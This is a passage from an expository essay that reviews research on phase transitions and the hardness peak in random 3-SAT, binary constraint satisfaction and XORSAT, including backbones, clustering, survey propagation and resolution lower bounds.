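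The median amount of computation peaked at a density of about 4.3, where half the instances were solvable. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* describes the curves from later experiments of this kind as very low below the threshold, rising steeply at it, and falling quickly above it.

*An empirical study of phase transitions in binary constraint satisfaction problems* (Prosser, 1996) is the most extensive of these early studies. Each of its basic problems has 20 variables, each with ten possible values. A constraint between two variables forbids some of the 100 possible pairs of values, and the share it forbids is its tightness. Prosser varied the tightness from 0.01 to 0.99 and the share of variable pairs with a constraint from a tenth to all of them. He generated 100 problems at each setting, or 99,000 in total. After each guess, his program rules out values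 that the guess has made impossible. When it reaches a dead end, it goes straight back to the guess that caused it. He measured search effort by counting how often the program checked whether a pair of values was compatible.

With constraints on half of the variable pairs, every problem in the sample was solvable at a tightness of 0.35 or below, and none was at 0.41 or above. The average number of checks the program needed peaked between these values, at 45,710 for a tightness of 0.38. One problem at a tightness of 0.27 needed fewer than 3,000. With constraints on every pair, the peak rose to 233,641 checks and moved to a tightness of 0.22. A second program needed about ten times as many checks on the hard problems, but its median number of checks peaked at the same tightness. The peak grew exponentially with the number of variables.

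In *Locating the phase transition in binary constraint satisfaction problems*, Smith and Dyer (1996) used much smaller problems, with eight variables, ten values each and a constraint between every pair. They generated 500 problems at each tightness near the transition and solved them with a similar look-ahead program. Exactly half the problems were solvable at a tightness of 0.48, and the median search effort was highest at 0.48 and 0.49.

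The effort needed to solve the problems rose sharply as unsolvable ones began to appear, then fell slowly. Smith and Dyer consider it an oversimplification to call the problems past the peak easy, since many are easy only compared with the unsolvable ones at the peak. The "easy, hard, easy" pattern in these problems therefore doesn't support expecting a rapid recovery after a difficult stretch.

### Where solutions run out

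One can roughly predict the location of the peak by counting solutions. With n true/false variables there are 2^n possible combinations of values. A 3-SAT condition rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a given combination satisfies it with probability 7/8. With m random conditions, the average number of solutions per instance is

expected number of solutions = 2^n × (7/8)^m

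Each condition therefore removes about 0.193 from the exponent. For n = 100, the expected number of solutions is 2^61.5 at a density of 2, and 2^17.8, or about 230,000, at the threshold density of 4.267. At a density of 6 it is 2^(−15.6), or about one per 50,000 instances.

The expected number of solutions falls to one at a density of 5.19. The threshold cannot be higher than this for large instances, because every solvable instance has at least one solution, so the share of solvable instances cannot exceed the average number of solutions. But the actual threshold is well below 5.19. At 4.267, instances have 230,000 solutions on average, yet nearly half have none.

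The reason is that solutions come in groups. A condition can hold in seven equally likely ways, and in three of them only one of its alternatives is true. In a typical solution at a density of 5.19, with 100 variables and 519 conditions, about 222 of the conditions (three sevenths) therefore depend on a single variable. If these are spread at random over the variables, about 11 variables will have no condition that depends on them alone, and flipping any one of those 11 gives another solution. An average of one solution per instance thus means that a few instances have many solutions and most have none.

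Counting expected solutions predicts the peak much better for the problems used by Prosser and by Smith and Dyer. With 20 variables, ten values and 95 constraints of tightness t, the expected number of solutions is 10^20 × (1 − t)^95, which equals one at t = 0.384, close to the observed peak at 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.215 for constraints on every pair of variables, where the peak was at 0.22, and 0.482 for the eight-variable problems. It fails when constraints are few: with constraints on only a tenth of the pairs, it gives 0.91, but the median cost peaked at 0.84. According to Smith and Dyer, such failures occur mainly because the number of solutions varies enormously from one instance to the next, as it does in 3-SAT.

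Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, turned the count into a measure that applies to many kinds of problem. They call it constrainedness and write it as the Greek letter kappa:

κ = 1 − log2(expected number of solutions) / n

Here n is the number of binary digits needed to specify a candidate solution, which for 3-SAT is the number of variables. If nothing is forbidden, all 2^n candidates are solutions and κ is 0. If the expected number of solutions is one, κ is 1. If no solutions are possible, κ is infinite. At the 3-SAT threshold, κ = 1 − 17.8/100 = 0.82.

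On this scale, very different problems have thresholds that are close together. Gent and colleagues put the threshold at 0.84 for 3-colouring and at 0.96 for splitting a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For a yes-or-no version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether any route is shorter than a given length, the threshold was 0.75 at every size they tested except the smallest, six cities.

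Kappa requires only a set of candidate solutions and the expected number that meet all the conditions, so it is the most general option for the quantity that the argument from constraint problems needs. However, Gent and colleagues stress that kappa describes a collection of problems rather than an individual one, so it too needs a method for generating problems.

### Fewer solutions and earlier dead ends

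The usual explanation of the peak is that extra conditions have two opposite effects. They remove solutions, so a program takes longer to find one, but they also let it abandon bad guesses sooner (called pruning).

A simple calculation shows both effects. Suppose a program sets the 100 variables of a 3-SAT instance in a fixed order and backs up whenever a condition fails. After k guesses, the only conditions it can have broken are those whose three variables are all among the first k. If q is the share of all possible triples of variables that lie within the first k, the average number of ways to set those k variables without breaking a condition is

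2^k × (1 − q/8)^m

This number grows at first, since each new variable doubles the possibilities, and usually shrinks later as more conditions apply. Its largest value is a rough measure of the work an exhaustive search would take.

| Constraint density | Expected number of solutions | Most partial settings still alive at any depth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2^61.5 | 2^62.5 |
| 4.267 | 2^17.8 | 2^43.8 |
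| 6 | 2^(−15.6) | 2^37.3 |
| 20 | 2^(−285) | 2^21.0 |

At a density of 2, there are half as many solutions as there are partial settings at the widest point, so the program finds one easily. At the threshold, nearly half the instances have no solution, and the program must work through all of the roughly 2^43.8 partial settings to prove it. At a density of 6, almost every instance requires a complete search, but the search is about 90 times smaller than at the threshold. At a density of 20, it covers only about two million settings. Real solvers do far less work because they deduce much between guesses, but the same two effects apply to them.

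The last column falls throughout, which suggests that the peak exists only because a program is allowed to stop at the first solution. Smith and Dyer confirmed this for their eight-variable problems. When their program had to find every solution, or prove that there were none, the median search effort fell smoothly through the transition as the constraints got tighter. The hardness peak therefore depends on the task of finding one acceptable answer as well as on the set of problems.

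### Problems with the same number of solutions

Mammen and Hogg tested a prediction of the usual explanation. If every problem has the same number of solutions, extra constraints can only improve pruning, so search effort should fall steadily. They generated problems with ten variables and three values each, and measured constraint by the number of forbidden pairs of values. They mostly used dynamic backtracking, a method that can revise an early guess without discarding all later ones. Across all problems, search effort peaked at about 85 forbidden pairs, close to the 83 at which the expected number of solutions is one.

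They then looked separately at problems with no solution and problems with exactly one. In both groups, difficulty still rose and then fell. For unsolvable problems, the peak came at about 60 forbidden pairs when they generated problems at random and kept the unsolvable ones, and at about 40 when they started from solvable problems and swapped constraints until no solution was left. A falling number of solutions cannot explain the peak in either group, because the number of solutions was fixed within each.

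Mammen and Hogg suggest that the size of the smallest contradiction affects how hard a problem is. They define a minimal unsolvable subproblem as a group of variables whose constraints cannot all hold, but could if any one of the variables were left out. In the earlier three-variable example, guessing that A was false turned B and C into such a group. The more variables a group has, the more guesses a program needs to expose the contradiction.

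A problem with few constraints can be unsolvable only if many of them fall on the same few variables, so the contradiction is small. With more constraints, contradictions can involve more variables, but when there are very many constraints, small contradictions are common. Problems with 50 or fewer forbidden pairs rarely contained more than one minimal unsolvable subproblem, while those with 140 contained 35 on average. The average size of the smallest such subproblem peaked at about 60 forbidden pairs for the first method of generating problems and about 40 for the second, and search cost peaked at the same points. Among 1,000 problems with 60 forbidden pairs, those where these subproblems were larger also took longer.

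This is good evidence that the usual explanation is incomplete, but it hardly affects the ordinary hardness peak, because unsolvable problems with few constraints are extremely rare. At 30 forbidden pairs, they made up less than one in a million problems, and Mammen and Hogg needed about six hours to generate each one. In an ordinary random sample, the switch from solvable to unsolvable problems still mostly explains the peak. The extra peak also depends on the search program. When Mammen and Hogg used plain backtracking, which always returns to the most recent guess, the search effort for unsolvable problems showed no peak. Smith and Dyer also found no peak for unsolvable problems, only a steady fall, perhaps because their samples contained none with few enough constraints.

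### Very hard problems in the easy region

Most of these results concern typical problems, but the hardest single problems often occur at other densities. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The Satisfiability Constraint Gap*, generated satisfiability problems with 100 variables whose conditions varied in length, averaging about three alternatives. They ran a simple Davis–Putnam program on 1,000 problems at each density and counted branches, the separate lines of guesses that the program followed to an end. The median peaked at nine branches, at a density of 3.9. The mean peaked at 62.5 branches, at a density of 2.4, even though most problems there were solvable and a typical one took only one or two branches.

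A few extreme cases caused the difference. Gent and Walsh repeated the experiment with 100,000 problems at each density, and the hardest problem, at a density of 2.9, took 185,902 branches. In a sample of 1,000, one such problem would raise the mean by about 186 branches and leave the median unchanged. The hardest problem at a density of 3.9 took only 10,959 branches. In this larger sample, the mean had its main peak at 3.6, much closer to the median's peak, and a smaller one at 3.0. Gent and Walsh nevertheless expect extreme cases in the mostly solvable region to dominate the mean for large enough problems, because the spread in difficulty grows quickly with problem size.

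Gent and Walsh compared problems of different sizes and estimated that the threshold for this mixed-length recipe is also about 2.9 for large problems, although most 100-variable problems at that density are still solvable. The separation is clearer in 3-colouring. They generated 1,000 random graphs with 40 nodes at each setting and translated them into satisfiability problems. The median number of branches was highest at 4.8 links per node, where the hardest graph took 4,139. At 3.2 links per node, one graph took 2,905,011 branches, about 700 times as many. Tad Hogg and Colin Williams had already found similar behaviour in 3-colouring with two specialised colouring programs, and described it as a second transition at a lower density than the one where solutions disappear. Random 3-SAT also has such cases, but they are much rarer, and Gent and Walsh needed samples of 100,000 to find them.

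The mean and the median do not always peak at different points. In Prosser's experiments they nearly always peaked together, although in problems with few constraints the hardest single case came earlier, at a tightness of 0.77 compared with 0.84 for the median. He suggests that his samples were too small, or that his program avoided some of the worst cases by jumping back. In the yes-or-no travelling salesman problem, the median had no peak. Gent and colleagues found that at least half the instances needed no backtracking at any level of constraint, so they plotted the 90th percentile of search effort, which did rise and fall.

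Which average matters depends on whether the searcher can skip problems. For someone who must solve every problem in a batch, the mean solving time matters, and it may be highest in a region where nearly every problem is easy, because a few very hard ones raise it. If the searcher can abandon a slow problem and try another, the relevant figure is closer to the median.

Gent and Walsh trace the extreme cases to what they call the constraint gap, a range of densities where the program can deduce little from each guess. In the mixed-length problems, the program deduced 73.5 values per guess at a density of 1.3, mostly because many variables appeared in only one form. At a density of 5.2 it deduced 33.8, mostly because conditions quickly had only one way left to be satisfied. Neither kind of deduction helped much between these densities, and at 2.5 the program deduced only 9.8 values per guess.

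The rare unsolvable problems in this gap often contain one small contradiction among many irrelevant conditions. The program keeps guessing values for variables that have nothing to do with the contradiction, and each guess can double the remaining work. Solvable problems can take just as long to solve if an early wrong guess leaves an unsolvable subproblem of this kind.

To check that these problems differ from those at the ordinary peak, Gent and Walsh deleted 20 conditions at random from the hardest unsolvable ones. Near the median's peak, the hardest problems were only just unsolvable, so the deletions made them solvable more often than typical unsolvable problems at the same density. In the gap, the deletions made the hardest problems solvable less often than typical ones, because most of the deleted conditions had been irrelevant.

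This can be reconciled with Mammen and Hogg's finding that small contradictions make a problem easy, because a small contradiction saves work only if the program can find it. Dynamic backtracking apparently focuses on the relevant variables, whereas a simple Davis–Putnam program does not.

The extreme cases are hard partly because of the program used to solve them. Gent and Walsh added a rule that looks for contradictions among conditions with only two alternatives, and it solved 92 of the 100 hardest unsolvable problems at a density of 2.6 without guessing, but one of the other eight still took 6,520 branches. Prosser found a problem at a tightness of 0.27, far below the peak, that took one of his programs more than 640,000 checks and the other fewer than 3,000.

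## Why instances near the threshold are hard, and for which solvers

The gap between Prosser's two programs shows how heavily difficulty can depend on the solver. But several features of the problems themselves also change at or near the threshold, which suggests that the hardness peak is not only a product of particular programs. How much each feature matters depends on the search method.

### The backbone

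The backbone of a solvable instance is the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. In the earlier example with A, B and C, A was true in every solution while B and C varied, so the backbone was A alone.

A large backbone makes guessing risky. Suppose half the variables are in the backbone and a program guesses values at random. Each guess has a one in four chance of ruling out every solution, and after ten guesses the chance of at least one such mistake is 94 per cent. If only one variable in a hundred is in the backbone, that chance is about 5 per cent. After such a mistake, the program has to exhaust a subproblem with no solution before it can correct the guess.

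In *2+ P-SAT*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues (1999) used methods from the physics of disordered materials, along with computer experiments, to study how the backbone grows. In large 3-SAT instances, it contains a negligible share of the variables below the threshold, then jumps to about half of them at a density of 4.27. Past the threshold there are no solutions, so they counted the variables that have the same value in every assignment that breaks as few conditions as possible. They calculated that a typical instance with 1,000 variables still has about 2^130 solutions at the threshold, so the backbone jumps while there are still many solutions.

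In 2-SAT, which is easy, the backbone grows continuously from zero instead of jumping. Monasson and colleagues therefore studied mixtures of conditions with two and three alternatives. The backbone grew continuously when at most about 41 per cent of the conditions had three alternatives, and jumped when the share was higher. Yet the mixed problem is NP-complete for any share above zero, so NP-completeness does not imply a jump. The researchers suggest that the jump makes the time needed to solve typical instances grow exponentially with size.

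A simple calculation explains why a large backbone cannot appear much before the threshold. Adding a condition to a solvable 3-SAT instance makes it unsolvable only if all three of the condition's variables are in the backbone, each with the wrong value. If f of the n variables are in the backbone, a random condition does this with probability

(f / 2n)^3

If half the variables are in the backbone, each added condition has a 1/64 chance of making the instance unsatisfiable, so the instance would stay satisfiable for only about 64 more conditions. Adding 64 conditions raises the density by 0.000064 when there are a million variables, but by 0.64 when there are 100. Small instances, which most experiments use, can therefore have large backbones well below the threshold.

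The same formula is central to a recent proof that the threshold exists. Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that random k-SAT, where each condition has k alternatives, has a fixed threshold for every k. Ehud Friedgut later proved that the switch from solvable to unsolvable gets sharper as instances grow, but his proof left open whether its location drifts with their size. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Carenini settled the question in 2026 and that an internal OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards. A key step in the OpenAI proof shows that the expected backbone, averaged over a wide range of densities, is at most a constant times n^(1/k), which for 3-SAT with a million variables is a constant times 100.

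Mathematicians have not yet proved the exact value of the threshold for 3-SAT. *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) proves that it is at most 4.26679, which matches the physicists' prediction to five decimal places. An older proof, cited in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026), gives a lower bound of 3.52. *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) derives an exact formula for the threshold, with help from ChatGPT, but whether the formula gives the predicted value for 3-SAT is still open. The paper also proves that at any fixed density above the threshold, every assignment breaks at least some fixed share of the conditions, so in large instances every assignment breaks many more than one or two.

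### Backbone fragility and local search

Instances near the threshold are also hard for local search, and wrong guesses cannot explain this because local search doesn't commit to guesses. Singer and colleagues studied a local search program called WSAT, which picks a broken condition at random and flips one of its variables, choosing one whose flip breaks no other condition if possible. They measured each instance's difficulty by the median number of flips over 1,000 runs.

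Andrew Parkes had already found that instances with 75 to 95 per cent of their variables in the backbone appear rapidly as density approaches the threshold. Soon after the threshold, they make up nearly all the instances that still have solutions. This would explain why searches get longer, but not why they get shorter again. Among instances with backbones of the same size, those with more conditions took fewer flips to solve.

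Singer and colleagues attribute the fall to backbone fragility. A backbone is fragile if deleting a few conditions at random makes it much smaller. In that case, many assignments are far from any solution but break only a few conditions, because they would be solutions if those conditions were absent. WSAT moves toward assignments that break few conditions, so it spends a long time far from any solution. At higher densities, more conditions support the backbone, and an assignment that is far from a solution breaks many of them.

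The evidence for this is good. WSAT usually reached an assignment that broke only a few conditions early in its search, and the distance from that assignment to the nearest solution was very strongly correlated with the length of the whole search. Among instances with the same density and backbone size, the more fragile ones tended to take longer. Deleting the conditions that WSAT most often left broken also shrank the backbone most.

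In one test, the researchers deleted conditions from an instance without changing its backbone, and the instance became considerably harder even though it had at least as many solutions as before. Constraint density is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, even among 3-SAT instances of the same size. The argument from constraint problems to takeoff assumes that some quantity in AI research corresponds to constraint density, but even a good measure of that quantity might not show what makes the research hard.

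### Clusters, frozen variables and the overlap gap

Two instances can have the same number of solutions in very different arrangements. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (Zhan, 2026) represents the eight combinations of values for three true/false variables as the corners of a cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one variable. If three conditions rule out the three corners next to "all false", then "all false" is still a solution, but no single flip leads from it to another one. The other four solutions are connected by sequences of single flips.

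Each connected group of solutions is a cluster, and a variable is frozen in a cluster if it has the same value in every solution in that cluster. All three variables are frozen in the "all false" cluster, but none is in the backbone, because each is true in some solution of the other cluster.

Physicists predict that the solutions of large random 3-SAT instances form one big cluster when there are few conditions per variable, and split into exponentially many clusters at about 3.86 conditions per variable. Zhan objects that the process must be gradual, because each condition rules out only certain assignments, and that separate clusters can appear with as few as three conditions. The two claims are compatible because the physicists' prediction is about typical large instances, while Zhan's example shows what is possible in an unusual one.

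Clustering alone does not prove that any algorithm fails, so theorists use the overlap gap property. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) defines this property roughly as any two solutions being either close together or far apart. Stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input does, fail on problems with this property.

The usual proof turns one instance into an unrelated one by replacing one condition at a time. A stable algorithm's answer can move only a short distance at each step, but its answers to the two unrelated instances are far apart, so at some step its answer must be at an intermediate distance from its first answer. If the gap also holds between solutions of different instances along the way, no solution exists at that distance, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one instance.

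David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced this method for independent sets, which are groups of nodes with no links between them. *Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs* (2026) recounts how they refuted a widely believed conjecture about the size of the independent sets that local algorithms could find in a sparse random graph. A local algorithm decides how to treat each node by looking only at its neighbourhood. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) adds that versions of the method rule out low-degree polynomials, a broad class of algorithms whose output is a fairly simple function of the input.

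For random k-SAT, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang proved that low-degree algorithms fail above a certain density, which is within a constant factor of the highest density at which any known fast algorithm succeeds. Their result is for large k and doesn't establish such a barrier for 3-SAT. When k is large, the known fast algorithms stop working far below the threshold. At k = 100, by the leading formulas, their limit is about a fifteenth of the threshold density.

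*Contested Cluster Selectors* (2026) points out that the overlap gap does not directly rule out methods that process the whole instance at once and whose output can change abruptly. Some easy optimization problems also have an overlap gap. A gap therefore identifies which methods will fail, but does not by itself make a problem hard.

### Survey propagation

In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used the physics of clusters to design an algorithm called survey propagation. It estimates how likely each variable is to be frozen at "true" or "false" in a randomly chosen cluster.

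The algorithm passes "warnings" from conditions to variables. A condition warns one of its variables if its other two variables are both forced to values that do not satisfy it, since the remaining variable must then satisfy it alone. Suppose A would satisfy two conditions by being true and one by being false, and every other variable in them has a 50 per cent chance of being forced the wrong way. Each condition then warns A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calculation for A is:

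1. No condition warns A to be true with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and none warns it to be false with probability 0.75.
2. The warnings do not conflict with probability 0.5625 + 0.75 − 0.5625 × 0.75 = 0.891.
3. If they do not conflict, A is forced to be true with probability (1 − 0.5625) × 0.75 / 0.891 = 0.37, forced to be false with probability 0.16, and free with probability 0.47.

The program repeats this for every variable, feeding the new probabilities back in until they settle. It then fixes a variable according to its estimated probabilities, simplifies the instance and starts again.

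Fast methods can still solve random 3-SAT instances well past the predicted clustering density of 3.86. Survey propagation finds solutions to very large instances close to the threshold, and WSAT also works well on hard instances near it.

Nobody fully understands why survey propagation works. Its inventors thought it could handle clustered solutions because it averages over clusters instead of individual solutions. Montanari (2024), in *Optimization of random cost functions and statistical physics*, writes that later rigorous work makes this explanation unlikely, and that nobody has analysed the algorithm's behaviour precisely. For large k, the related algorithms that theorists have analysed fail over a wide range of densities below the threshold. Survey propagation's success on 3-SAT is therefore weak evidence about problems with longer conditions.

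### Tasks and methods with their peaks elsewhere

Survey propagation, WSAT and backtracking programs all look for one solution, but other tasks are hardest at other densities. Knowledge compilation, for example, turns an instance into a compact diagram of all its solutions so that later questions about them are quick to answer. Gao, Yin and Xu (2011), in *Phase Transitions in Knowledge Compilation*, compiled random 3-SAT instances with up to 60 variables into two kinds of diagram, averaging over 1,000 instances at each density. The average size of both kinds peaked at a density of 1.8, where almost every instance is solvable and finding one solution is easy.

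With no conditions, all 2^60 combinations of 60 variables are solutions, and a tiny diagram represents them all. Near the threshold, only about 2^10 solutions remain on average, and these don't need a large diagram either. At a density of 1.8 there are about 2^39, and the conditions have removed enough combinations to leave an irregular pattern that does not compress well. The study found that diagrams grow at low densities because a new condition usually forces the program to split a path that many solutions share, which adds nodes. At higher densities, a new condition mostly deletes paths.

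Smith and Dyer's program had no such peak when it listed all solutions one by one instead of compressing them. Whether and where a peak appears can therefore depend on the form of the answer.

Schawe, Bleim and Hartmann (2017), in *Phase Transitions of the Typical Algorithmic Complexity of the Random Satisfiability Problem*, tested linear programming, a standard method for practical optimization. They wrote "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so that a condition such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false" becomes

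A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 1

They then let the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem quick to solve. If the answer contains only ones and zeros, it solves the original instance. But setting every variable to ½ always satisfies the inequalities, since each left-hand side is then 1.5. To avoid such answers, they gave the program a quantity to maximize. Maximizing the sum of all the variables typically solved large instances up to a density of 1.25, and maximizing the total number of alternatives that held solved them up to 2.36.

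Schawe and colleagues compared these limits with many known changes in the structure of random instances and found no match, but they still believe some structural change must be responsible. They may be right, but the same linear programming method stopped working at different densities depending on an arbitrary choice of what to maximize.

| Constraint density in random 3-SAT | What happens there |
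|---|---|
| 0.90 | Linear programming stops working if one first translates the instance into a graph problem |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | Running time peaks for two programs that count solutions |
| 1.25 | Linear programming stops working when it maximizes the sum of the variables |
| 1.64 | It is no longer enough to set variables that appear in only one form |
| 1.8 | The size of compiled diagrams peaks |
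| 2.36 | Linear programming stops working when it maximizes the alternatives that hold |
| 3.86 | Solutions shatter into clusters, according to physicists |
| 4.27 | Solutions disappear, and the cost of finding one peaks for backtracking and local search |

The threshold does not depend on the solver, and evidence suggests that some of the difficulty near it doesn't either. Singer and colleagues cite a study in which the random instances that were hard for one local search program were usually hard for others. They also cite a conjecture by Stephen Cook and David Mitchell that every reasonable complete method, meaning one that can also prove an instance unsolvable, has a peak in the computation it needs on random k-SAT. But most of these programs resemble one another. To test whether the structure of an instance makes it hard for every solver, we need a problem with the same structure and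 a very different method for solving it.

### XORSAT

Random XORSAT is such a problem. Each of its conditions specifies whether the number of true variables among a given three is odd or even. With 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", a small instance could be:

1. A + B + C is odd.
2. A + B + D is even.
3. A + C + D is even.

Adding the first two conditions cancels A and B, because each appears twice, and leaves C + D odd. The third condition then requires A to be true. The first condition now requires B and C to be equal, and D must be the opposite of C. There are two solutions: either A and D are true and B and C are false, or A, B and C are true and D is false.

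This instance has every structural feature discussed so far. Its backbone is A. Its two solutions form separate clusters because moving between them requires flipping B, C and D together, and flipping only one or two of them breaks a condition. A local search moving from one solution to the other would have to break conditions before it could satisfy them all again. But Gaussian elimination, which adds conditions together to cancel variables, found both solutions without any search.

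In *Simplest random K-satisfiability problem*, Ricci-Tersenghi, Weigt and Zecchina analysed large random instances of this kind. Local search finds solutions quickly up to 0.818 conditions per variable. At that density, exponentially many dead ends appear, which are assignments that break some conditions and that no small change improves. Programs that accept only improvements get stuck, and randomized ones slow down sharply. The solutions disappear at 0.918, where a fixed share of the variables suddenly joins the backbone, much as in 3-SAT.

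If a variable appears in only one condition, we can drop that condition and set the variable at the end to satisfy it. Repeating this step removes nearly everything when the density is below 0.818, but above that density it leaves a large core in which every variable appears in at least two conditions. Moving from one solution of the core to another requires flipping either none or two of the variables in each condition. Flipping one variable therefore means flipping a second in each of its conditions, and these flips require others. In a large random core, the changes spread to a substantial share of the variables, so the solutions are far apart.

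Gaussian elimination avoids these difficulties because it treats the conditions as linear equations. It takes about n^3 steps for n variables at any density. For 1,000 variables that is a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. A Davis–Putnam program, which guesses values and backtracks, takes exponential time on the same instances past the threshold. The structure explains why several families of methods fail, but it does not make the problem hard for every solver.

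Gaussian elimination works only because all the equations have to hold exactly. Past the threshold, they cannot all hold, and finding the assignment that breaks the fewest is very hard. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues knew of no global method for it. Gaussian elimination also does not carry over to 3-SAT, whose conditions are not linear equations. XORSAT shows that neither a threshold, nor clusters, nor a jump in the backbone is enough to create a hardness peak for all methods. It does not show that a clever enough method would remove every peak.

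### How easy the far side is

To finish with an unsolvable instance, a solver must prove that it has no solution. Backtracking programs in effect do this by resolution, which combines two conditions into a new one. For example, "A is true or B is true" and "A is false or C is true" together imply "B is true or C is true". The proof is complete when it reaches a condition with no alternatives left. If even the shortest resolution proof is long, every Davis–Putnam program will be slow, no matter how well it guesses.

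For random 3-SAT at any fixed density of 5.6 or more, the shortest resolution proof almost always has at least (1 + ε)^n steps, for some constant ε > 0. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) proves this bound, with much of the argument checked by computer. It uses 5.6 only because simple counting shows that large instances above that density almost always have no solution. The threshold theorem now shows the same for any fixed density above the threshold, so the exponential bound applies there too.

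An exponential bound with a small ε can be hard to notice in experiments on small instances. If ε were 0.01, the bound would be about 3 steps for 100 variables, 21,000 for 1,000 and 10^43 for 10,000. Most of the early experiments used 100 variables or fewer, so their fast runs past the peak do not mean that large instances there are easy.

The difficulty also falls slowly as density increases. The earlier estimate of an exhaustive search, which counted the partial settings that break no condition, gives a simple rule for high densities d:

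largest number of partial settings ≈ 2^(0.91n / √d)

The density has to quadruple to halve the exponent. With 1,000 variables, the search covers about 2^435 partial settings at the threshold and about 2^203 at a density of 20, which is still far too many to be practical. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* gives a method for 3-SAT that chooses variables better, so its exponent shrinks in inverse proportion to the density. Even so, its running time is guaranteed to be polynomial only once the number of conditions approaches the square of the number of variables.

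Resolution is a weak proof method, as XORSAT shows, and a stronger one might allow shorter proofs. Some other methods have limits too. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) establishes one for a proof system that includes reasoning about remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even, although the result concerns conditions whose length grows with the number of variables.

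Linear programming in its basic form can never show that a 3-SAT instance is unsolvable, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies the inequalities however many conditions there are. Instances far above the threshold therefore never become easy for it.

Solvable 3-SAT instances on the far side of the threshold get easier as conditions are added because, although the extra conditions make solutions rarer, they also provide more evidence of what the solution is. Suppose we choose a solution in advance and then draw only conditions that it satisfies. For each set of three variables, the solution satisfies seven of the eight possible conditions, and any given variable appears with its correct value in four of those seven. Each variable therefore tends to appear slightly more often in its correct form, so a solver could give each variable the value it appears with most often. At a density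 of 4.27, where a variable appears about 13 times, this gets roughly 70 per cent of the variables right. At a density of 100, it gets over 99 per cent right.

XORSAT conditions contain no such evidence. Each one is equivalent to four 3-SAT conditions, in which every variable appears twice negated and twice unnegated. Ricci-Tersenghi and colleagues hid solutions in XORSAT instances past the threshold and found these instances hard for local search throughout that region. A Davis–Putnam program found the hidden solutions faster than it could prove similar instances unsolvable, but both took exponential time. The difficulty of heavily constrained solvable problems for local search therefore depends on whether their conditions contain evidence of the solution.

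### Random and industrial instances

These densities all describe randomly generated instances. If the conditions can be chosen freely, density guarantees very little. Zhan points out that eight conditions on the same three variables are enough to make an instance unsolvable. With 100 variables, that is a density of 0.08. At the other extreme, an instance with 100 variables can have more than 11,000 distinct conditions per variable and still have a solution.

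Industrial instances come from tasks such as planning or timetabling, so their conditions are not random. The same few resources may appear in thousands of conditions, or a large problem may consist of many similar parts with few links between them. A solver can exploit these regularities, so an industrial instance can be far easier than a random one of the same size and density. It can also be harder if its conditions combine in ways the solver in use handles poorly.

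Singer and colleagues argue that random instances are worth studying because they have no regularities. Such instances represent the challenge that remains when no knowledge of the subject is available, or when all of it has already been used. On that view, the hardness peak is most relevant to problems whose structure nobody can exploit any further. XORSAT shows how hard it can be to tell whether a problem has reached that point. Its instances are even harder for local search than random 3-SAT, although every condition contains the regularity that makes them easy for a solver that uses it.

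## Whether a search gets easier as it nears a solution

Finding out whether a search gets easier towards the end requires following individual runs. In *Trajectories in phase diagrams, growth processes and computational complexity*, Cocco and Monasson followed a Davis–Putnam program through random 3-SAT instances and worked out how the unsolved part of an instance changes during the search.

Whenever the program sets a variable, the remaining instance gets smaller and its make-up changes. If the program makes A true, every condition that includes "A is true" disappears, and every condition that includes "A is false" loses that alternative and has two left. This leaves a mixture of two- and three-alternative conditions. Monasson and colleagues mapped where such mixtures stop being solvable. If no more than about 41 per cent of the conditions have three alternatives, solutions disappear when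 the two-alternative conditions outnumber the variables. If the share is higher, solutions disappear before that point, because the three-alternative conditions matter too.

Each run traces a path across this map, and how long the run takes depends mainly on whether the path crosses the boundary between solvable and unsolvable mixtures.

### Paths that cross the boundary

Cocco and Monasson's program picks one of the shortest remaining conditions at random and sets one of its variables so as to satisfy it. Suppose the instance starts at density d and a share u of its variables is still unset. Until the program has to backtrack, the remainder follows two formulas, which Cocco and Monasson, in *Analysis of the computational complexity of solving random satisfiability problems*, take from earlier work by Chao and Franco:

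three-alternative conditions per unset variable = d × u²

two-alternative conditions per unset variable = ¾ × d × (1 − u²) + ln u

The logarithm is negative and accounts for the short conditions that the program's choices satisfy. At a starting density of 2.8, the formulas give:

| Share of variables set | Three-alternative conditions per unset variable | Two-alternative conditions per unset variable |
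|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 87% | 0.05 | 0 |

The last column is also the chance that the program can deduce the next variable's value instead of guessing it. Halfway through, it deduces 88 per cent of the values. The pressure from short conditions rises to a maximum near the middle of the run and then eases, a bit like the difficulty of Bostrom's jigsaw. But the middle still takes little work. According to a formula by Frieze and Suen, about 35 per cent of runs at this density never meet a contradiction, and about 94 per cent never do at a density of 2. The others need so little backtracking that the total work grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

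The second formula also gives the lowest starting density at which a run reaches the boundary. Its largest value over a run is ¾d − ½ − ½ ln(3d/2), which equals 1 when d is 3.003. A run that starts at that density just touches the boundary after setting 53 per cent of the variables. At that point the two-alternative conditions, which are easy to solve on their own, determine whether the remainder has a solution. In *The Interface between P and NP*, Walsh built five more mixtures of an easy problem and an NP-complete one, and found that the easy part can dominate in many but not all of them.

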